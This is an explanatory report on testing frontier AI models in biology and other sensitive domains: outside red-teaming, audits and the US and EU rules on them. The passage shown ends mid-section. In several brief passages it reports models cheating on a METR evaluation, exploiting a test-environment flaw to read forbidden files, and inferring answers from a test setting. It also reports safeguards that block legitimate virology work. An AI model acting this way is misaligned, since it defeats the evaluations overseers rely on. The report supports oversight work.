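# Testing High-Capability AI Models in Sensitive Domains: Evaluation Requirements, Access for Outside Red-Teamers, and Certification

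## Why outsiders test AI models, and the terms used

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One model can write software, answer medical questions and plan laboratory work, so a single release may affect many fields. Developers test these models before release, partly to learn whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. At first, developers chose the tests, ran them and judged the results themselves, and no law required them to do so. Government institutes and private research groups now test many of the leading models too, and some legislators want to require outside assessment.

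The group has no agreed boundary. Several US laws set it at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

In September 2026 OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra and had to decide how dangerous the model was in biology. One of its tests came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, and had 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. A model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited for comparison averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who beats four-fifths of the others. Astra scored 55.78%,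 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model.

OpenAI needed more than that score because its policy has two danger levels in biology. A model at the High level can give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. A model at the Critical level can, among other things, help experts create a highly dangerous new one. Astra crossed the warning line on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI treated it as High. For Critical, the company used four tests of biological prediction. In one, the model predicts how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of various mammals. Astra stayed below the line on all four, and OpenAI concluded that its existing High safeguards were enough.

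That conclusion may well be right. Astra scored 0.42 on the coronavirus test, far below the threshold of 0.75. But OpenAI wrote that thresholds were difficult to set for three of the four tests, and it chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. So the company that wanted to release the model also picked the tests and decided what counted as passing. Readers of the system card have to trust that 0.75 was a sensible threshold.

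Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a similar judgement about a model it released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this view "with some uncertainty", and its own staff had run most of the tests. In June, Anthropic had already described the same judgement about an earlier model, Mythos 5, as "much less clear" than for the models before it.

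### Sensitive domains

A sensitive domain is a field in which a model can do grave harm. In biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cybersecurity, the main worry is that a model could enable someone to cause mass harm. In medicine, banking and infrastructure such as power and water, the worry is that a model's errors could injure people or disrupt services they depend on. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish deliberate misuse from unintended behaviour, and give false medical information as an example of the latter.

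The distinction changes how one interprets a test result. A high score on virology troubleshooting is a warning, while a high score on medical questions is good news for a hospital. Similarly, a model should refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but it has failed if it refuses to answer a nurse's question about a dose. Weapons testers also have to consider a determined adversary, while a hospital mostly has to worry about honest staff who trust a wrong answer. Some fields belong in both groups. For example, an attacker could use a model against a water company's computers, and a model run by the company could make a mistake with no attacker involved.

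### Evaluations, safeguards, red-teaming and audits

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A capability evaluation measures only what the model can do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes several capability evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. For these tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points above the previous model.

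Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Refusals also hide what a model can do, so testers ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In one SecureBio task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening software used by companies that sell DNA. The version meant for release refused, while the helpful-only version reliably found a known method, though one that a real attacker would find inconvenient.

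Even a well-elicited score is only indirect evidence of danger. The measure that ultimately matters is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have. Measuring uplift requires human volunteers and, for laboratory skills, a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged that further studies of this kind might overturn its High rating for Astra.

Safeguards are the measures that prevent harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on what goes in and comes out, and checks on who holds an account. They can also hinder legitimate work. As of August 2026, Anthropic was still passing virology requests from its public Fable model to a weaker one, and acknowledged that this made Fable unfit for professional biology research. A test of safeguards therefore has to count harmless requests that are blocked as well as harmful ones that get through. SecureBio's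 test mixes high-risk prompts with harmless biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI had given a limited set of trusted organisations access to the model, so the result came too late to inform that initial release.

In red-teaming, people or programs actively try to make a model or its safeguards fail, changing their approach as they learn instead of following a fixed list of prompts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began red-teaming OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI described the work as a continuing collaboration that did not depend on any one launch. A free-form session with a model is not red-teaming unless the testers are trying to make it fail. In April 2026, for example,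 three scientists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in open conversation with early versions of GPT-5.5. They noticed that innocent-sounding framings weakened some refusals, but they had not made a concerted attempt to break the safeguards, and they said they were uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around them.

An audit checks a company's claims, records and practices against a standard, and may include testing the model. In the Astra case, an auditor might ask to see the 14 surveyed experts' answers and check whether they support a line at 0.75. The outside group MCNAIR did a small part of this work when it reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1. It found that Anthropic had relied mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to supply good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Brundage and colleagues would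 not count this review as a full audit because their definition requires deep access to non-public information. MCNAIR could examine Anthropic's reasoning but had only the company's account of what happened in the red-teaming sessions.

Testing measures something about a model. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a testing or auditing body is competent. Licensing is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as carrying out official assessments. A model can undergo extensive testing without any certification, accreditation or licensing. SecureBio's scores for Astra, for example, were not a certification. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging the field to set up an accreditation programme for auditors of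 frontier AI.

### Why outsiders, and what insiders know better

The simplest argument for outside testing is that developers have a conflict of interest. Delaying a release costs a developer money and may let rivals catch up. Brundage and colleagues think the public is right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how the practice has gone in other industries. The conflict matters even if nobody fakes a result, because testing a model involves dozens of small choices, such as which tests to retire as too easy and how to score a refusal, and the developer makes them all. Sometimes a developer makes a choice that goes against its own interest. For example, OpenAI also calculated Astra's scores with refusals counted as correct answers, which raises the virology result to 63.11% and makes the model look more dangerous. But outsiders can only give a company credit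 for the choices it discloses.

Outside testers also have conflicts of interest. Developers pay SecureBio for some of its assessments. SecureBio says that payment never depends on the results, that it discloses the funding, and that developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio set these rules for itself. Across the field, according to Brundage and colleagues, testers usually get access through individually negotiated contracts, and developers can do much to shape the timing, scope and publication of the work.

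A second reason to use outside testers is their expertise, and developers largely agree. SecureBio produced OpenAI's virology test. The three scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, accepts in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that companies may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects.

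Outside testers often confirm a developer's own results, but sometimes they find problems. SecureBio's score for Astra on the virology test was 57.8%, close to OpenAI's own figure, although SecureBio excluded refused questions from the calculation. OpenAI reported that the research group METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but caught the model cheating so often that it did not consider the result robust. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity. These examples come from documents that the developers published, so they are a poor guide to how often outside testers and companies disagree.

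Public trust is another reason for outside testing. Companies could publish more about their own tests, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for that purpose, beginning with chemical and biological tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used it to examine three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025. Better reports help other specialists check the method, but companies can't publish all the evidence. A full account of how a model got past DNA screening would be useful to an attacker, and some of the other details are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to see the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

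Developers reply that insiders know the system best. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them. It adds that few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

One of OpenAI's protein tests is good evidence for the point about knowledge. The model had to pick out the working designs from a set of five without being told how many worked. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test software. The company is retiring the test. An outsider would have needed those transcripts, and time to read them, to catch the same flaw. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for one week, and the model refused so many steps in a protein-design test that the testers could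 conclude little from the rest.

This is a strong argument for letting insiders do most of the testing and for making them help the outsiders. It is a much weaker argument for letting insiders judge the results alone, because they have an interest in releasing the system however well they know it. Independent assessors also still need good tests. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

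### From voluntary promises to law

Outside testing of frontier models began as a promise by companies. In July 2023, seven US developers told the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. Companies then wrote their own policies on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. By then, governments were building their own testing teams. Britain set up what is now UK AISI in November 2023, and the United States followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both relied on the companies' cooperation for early access to models.

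Binding rules arrived in 2025 and 2026, first in the European Union and California. Anthropic says it now engages outside evaluators under a compliance framework that it wrote to meet those two sets of rules, among others. Governments have also begun to influence releases directly. In June 2026, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

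## What laws and bills require of the largest developers

No US law requires outsiders to test a frontier model. California makes the largest developers publish how they use outside testers, New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028. A bill in Massachusetts would require outsiders to evaluate the models at least every four months. In the European Union, developers must test their own most capable models, and several of the leading companies have also agreed, with exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators.

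These requirements are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer's safety policy promises that outside virologists will test every new model. A duty to describe its use of outsiders makes the developer publish that promise. An audit checks whether the developer hired the virologists and handled their findings as the policy promised. A duty to have the model tested would require the virologists' tests even if the developer had never planned them. A developer can pass an audit with a dangerous model if its own policy allowed the release.

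### Which companies and which harms

California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three statutes by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Almost all the requirements that involve outsiders apply only to large frontier developers.

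The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
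- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already public in a similar form does not count. Nor does harm to which the model made no material contribution.

This definition leaves out many of the harms in sensitive domains. If a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug to hundreds of hospitals, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident, and the model would not have done any of the three things on the list. The definition also treats hacking oddly. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid and approved every step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition.

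A bill in Congress would partly close that gap. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and bases its test on whether the model's help was publicly available, rather than on whether it was expert-level.

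The FRONTIER Act also classifies companies differently, by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The lower tier would cover heavily funded start-ups with little revenue, which the state laws mostly exempt.

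The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This may be a mistake, because if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall below the computing threshold and the department would be unable to lower it.

The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. This definition is much broader than the American one and has no minimum number of deaths.

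### Describing the use of outside testers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework covers matters such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards triggered at those thresholds, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

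Among other things, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. Latham & Watkins call this a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate. A developer that used no outsiders could presumably comply by saying so. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

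The RAISE Act has no rules on who is qualified to assess a model or what an assessment should include. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective*, a critical essay on the law, points out that developers also don't have to share outside assessors' results with the state.

These duties still have some force because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promises that outside virologists will test each model, skipping that testing is a violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, though the state laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. These obligations give a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

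Penalties reach $1 million in California. In New York, they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life.

California and New York both considered requiring audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but later dropped it after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus that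 developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, but there is much less agreement about who should check those frameworks.

### Auditing compliance

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

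The auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties under the law, which include publishing a framework, following it, reporting on new models and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not require the auditor to test the model or decide whether it is safe. For GPT-6 Astra, an Illinois auditor could check that OpenAI had acted on the coronavirus score as its policy required, but would not have to judge the threshold.

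The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, contains the detailed rules. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year would still be under pressure to report favorably.

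The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The amendment's examples include limits on taking notes, a ban on copying or removing documents, and a requirement to read them on the company's premises.

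The resulting report must include:

- whether the company substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them the power to act;
- the names of the auditors, their conflicts of interest and their procedures for managing them;
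- the method, the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy permits. Under the amendment, even the copy that Illinois officials can request may contain redactions, so they may never see the full audit.

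A company that fails to commission an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the state finds them equivalent and they also include independent audits.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. They called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center thinks this argument is weak, but the shortage is real. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The objection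 matters less for an audit of compliance than it would for an audit of safety, because auditors already check whether companies follow their own written procedures and can use the company's framework as the standard.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit nationally. Starting a year after enactment, every large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor annually to check whether the developer is complying with its own framework. The auditor would have a right to timely access to staff, systems, and documents. Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a company that ignored the duty for a month could owe about $30 million. The federal government could also ask a court to order compliance.

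A government-licensed verifier would assess whether very large developers' frameworks and safeguards were adequate, and would report to the Commerce Department and the company at least every six months. The bill defines adequate as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A company could therefore follow its framework and still fail the assessment. The verifier would probably want to test models, but the bill leaves the choice of methods to verifiers and the officials who license them.

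The FRONTIER Act would also override state law, so it matters to companies deciding how much to invest in preparing for Illinois's requirements. In California, the proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Testing the model itself

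Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The developer may use its own staff or independent outside testers. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of the three state laws imposes a duty to test.

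The requirement for outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while other companies have to show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

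Under that chapter, a signatory has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" on that risk than a model that has already been through a full assessment. It can also do so if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

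The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update, though the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is similar. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified outside evaluator is more worrying, even though the Code requires them to search first. Such evaluators are scarcest in the most specialised fields, so a developer might use the exception when it most needs an outside opinion.

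Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, again with some exceptions. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or other means, including source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.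 Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

European law allows compulsory outside testing only after the Commission decides to investigate. Routine outside testing depends on a company signing the Code and not using an exception.

A Massachusetts bill would write routine outside evaluation into law. In July 2026, the state Senate added frontier AI rules to its version of an economic development bill, as Section 164 of S.3228. The section uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other states. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also nearly identical, except that exactly 50 victims or exactly $1 billion in damage would meet the definition.

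Section 164 contains all three kinds of duty. A large developer would have to describe its use of outsiders in its framework, undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and hire at least one outside party to evaluate its models for every type of catastrophic risk. It would also have to publish its own risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover any model the developer uses internally that is materially more capable than those it has released.

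The company must engage an outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and outside evaluations must take place at least every 120 days. A company that updated its report every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year to meet both deadlines. One that updated every 120 days could meet them with three.

The evaluators would judge each type of catastrophic risk based on the model's capabilities, the ways someone might misuse it and the company's safeguards. They would also assess whether the model could increase the danger by automating AI research. Then they would review the company's own risk report, including its reasoning and redactions, and state whether they disagreed with any of its claims. A reviewer of Astra might therefore have to judge the threshold itself.

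Under Section 164, evaluators would get unredacted documents and access to the company's most capable frontier models, and the company would have to answer their questions reasonably. Illinois, by contrast, gives its auditors no explicit right to use a model. Section 164 does not list specific tests or set a pass mark. An evaluator could rely heavily on the company's own experiments, though it would have to disclose its method. The evaluator, not the company, would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety.

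The independence rules are stricter than in Illinois. An evaluator must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. It must give the attorney general a written certificate disclosing its funding and any recent work for the developer. The developer may pay the evaluator, at market rates, only if the state has not arranged other funding.

Enforcement looks weaker in the Massachusetts bill. Penalties are again up to $1 million and then $3 million, for failures such as missing documents, false statements and breaches of the company's own framework. But the bill does not list failure to hire an evaluator, whereas Illinois explicitly penalises failure to commission an audit. The attorney general might argue that the company had failed to publish the required link to the evaluator's report, but that is an awkward way to enforce the bill's most important duty. The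 start date is also unclear, because one provision has evaluations begin on 1 January 2027 while another brings the whole chapter into force on 1 July. The later date presumably governs.

### The dispute over Massachusetts

Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill and asked them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks's *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

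OpenAI objects that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. But Section 164 does not require a company to wait for an outside evaluation before releasing a model. Evaluations follow a calendar, so a company could release a model and have outsiders evaluate it up to four months later. The state also could not use the findings to halt development. Some delay is still possible, because frequent reviews would take up safety staff's time and a company might hold a model back to avoid a bad report.

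Timing is probably a bigger problem for the bill's supporters. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to Astra in about three months. At that pace, the outside evaluation of a model could reach the public just before the company replaces it.

OpenAI also wants states to adopt a uniform standard. Inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion," said Donnie Fowler, the company's head of US state policy. This is a better argument, because companies do lose time reconciling slightly different deadlines and definitions. But Massachusetts has mostly copied the other states' definitions. It adds the evaluation, which OpenAI's preferred standard would remove.

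Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The Massachusetts evaluation would be much more intrusive, as Fowler suggests, but the comparison overstates what the Illinois audit examines. A car inspector looks at the car itself, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own procedures.

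The bill may well fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House passed its version 148–2 on 8 July without any frontier AI rules (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July and had not finished by 3 December. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, does not expect the legislature to finish every bill now in negotiation (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026). Any bill that has not reached Governor Maura Healey by the end of the session on 5 January 2027 will expire. Healey left these rules out of the original proposal. She could veto the AI section alone, since the governor can strike individual sections of a money bill (MAPC, *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)*, 2026).

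### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has $600 million in annual revenue and offers a general-purpose model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, in the United States and Europe. The training compute is twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one. Because the company's revenue also exceeds the $500 million threshold, it counts as a large frontier developer in all four states.

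| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Duties involving outsiders | Must outsiders test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish how it uses them | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Publish how it uses them | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Publish how it uses them; annual compliance audit | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | None routinely under the Act itself; outside evaluation under the Code | Only if it signed the Code and no exception applies, or if the Commission investigates |
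| Massachusetts S.3228 | In negotiation | Publish how it uses them; annual audit; evaluation at least every 120 days | Outsiders must evaluate it, but may choose their methods |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress | Publish how it uses them; annual audit, if it has spent $1 billion on AI in 36 months | No |

The company is too small to be a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so no licensed verifier would assess it. Even at $600 million a year, its revenue over three years would be $1.8 billion, and the threshold is $5 billion. Whether it counts as a large developer depends on how much it spends on AI.

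For a company of this size, the penalty for a first violation in any of the states would be at most 0.17% of annual revenue, and a $3 million penalty would be 0.5%. The maximum fine in the EU would be at least $18 million, or 3% of annual revenue. The EU fine is the only penalty now in force that might cost more than a serious programme of outside testing.

If the same company had revenue of $450 million, it would no longer count as large in any of the states. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework, audit or outside evaluation. Its model would be just as capable, and its duties in Europe would stay the same.

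## How a legal duty becomes a test that a model can fail

A law might require developers to achieve "acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk". No model can fail that requirement as written. If a developer cited filters that block thousands of dangerous requests a day, and a critic cited one user who got past them, a court would have little basis for deciding who was right. Someone first has to decide which harm matters, what the model must do or refuse to do in a test, and what result counts as a failure.

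UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes one way to turn a risk into a test. Evaluators start with a risk model, an account of how a particular kind of person could use an AI system to cause a particular harm. From this they derive a capability threshold, an ability that would remove an obstacle now stopping such people. They then choose tests for that ability and define beforehand which results count as above the threshold. UK AISI called this approach a long-term ambition.

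The table applies this approach to biology. Its figures are illustrative and do not appear in any law. The attacker comes from a sample threat description that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, their reporting standard.

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Harm and actor | A small group with at most undergraduate science training and about $15,000 tries to make one of the most dangerous known pathogens |
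| Task that stands for the harm | Get correct, usable advice on laboratory steps that usually defeat novices |
| Version and safeguards | The exact version that the public will use, with all its filters on |
| Elicitation effort | 300 separate attempts by trained red-teamers, who may use any prompt and any common software tool |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, and the filters block no more than 5% of harmless biology questions |
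| Tolerated error | A system whose true success rate is 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing |
| Consequence | The developer may not release the model until it has fixed the weakness and passed a new set of attempts |

Without the limit on harmless questions, a developer could pass by blocking all biology.

### From the harm to a task

The choice of attacker affects even the wording of the prompts. If the attacker is a novice, UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. An expert would probably ask better questions and get better answers. If a law doesn't specify the attacker, the developer can test against whichever attacker makes the model look safest.

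Testers can't safely find out whether a model would help someone make a real pathogen, so they need a substitute. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice questions about virology experiments, on the assumption that laboratory technique is a major barrier for novices. They acknowledge in their sample report that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers would probably not need. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure only general microbiology. It also worries that a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find hidden text in a target computer, may measure puzzle-solving more than skill at real attacks.

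One substitute is rarely enough. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Convenience can also distort the choice of substitute. NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who automate grading may gradually favour whatever a machine can score.

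A duty of "mitigation" requires two tests, one of the model's capabilities and one of its safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually test capabilities first, then test safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. A high capability score should trigger a duty to have working safeguards, and the developer would breach that duty if the safeguards failed. The score itself shouldn't be an offence, since a model that can help a novice grow a virus can also help a vaccine researcher. The rule in the table covers only the safeguards. For the capability test, the testers would want the helpful-only model with the filters off.

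A version number may not be enough to identify what was tested. Companies that host models sometimes compress them or limit how much text they can handle at once, and NAAIMES notes that the same model can then have materially different abilities. It recommends recording the host, the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

### How hard the testers try

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models; on the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a law had set a threshold of 80%, the model would have been above it on the adapted setup and below it on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on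 the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so which company's model ranks higher also depends on which Astra score one uses.

The relevant score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to grade answers the same way, but allows them to adapt prompts and settings to each model when measuring what it can do. Tests for dangerous capabilities should usually use the adapted setup, because an attacker can adapt too. A hospital choosing a model should care more about the setup its staff will use.

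Legislators could demand "best efforts" at elicitation, but people would then argue about what that phrase means. UK AISI acknowledged that its own methods were still far from matching what a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model. A more realistic rule would set a minimum. It could specify the hours of expert work, the computing time, the tools and whether testers may fine-tune the model. It should also specify the number of attempts per question, because the score depends heavily on whether testers count the average attempt or the best one. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time.

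Elicitation can also make a model look too capable. If testers repeatedly tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the prompts will fit those questions and the score will be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

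That split makes the final score less precise. A test with 322 questions, the size of SecureBio's virology test, would have only about 80 left for the final score. For scores near a threshold of 31%, the margin of error would grow from about 5 percentage points to about 10. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and testers with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning.

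### Setting the threshold before testing

A threshold is more credible if the testers chose it before they saw the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether the testers did so. The strongest thresholds "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability with high confidence.

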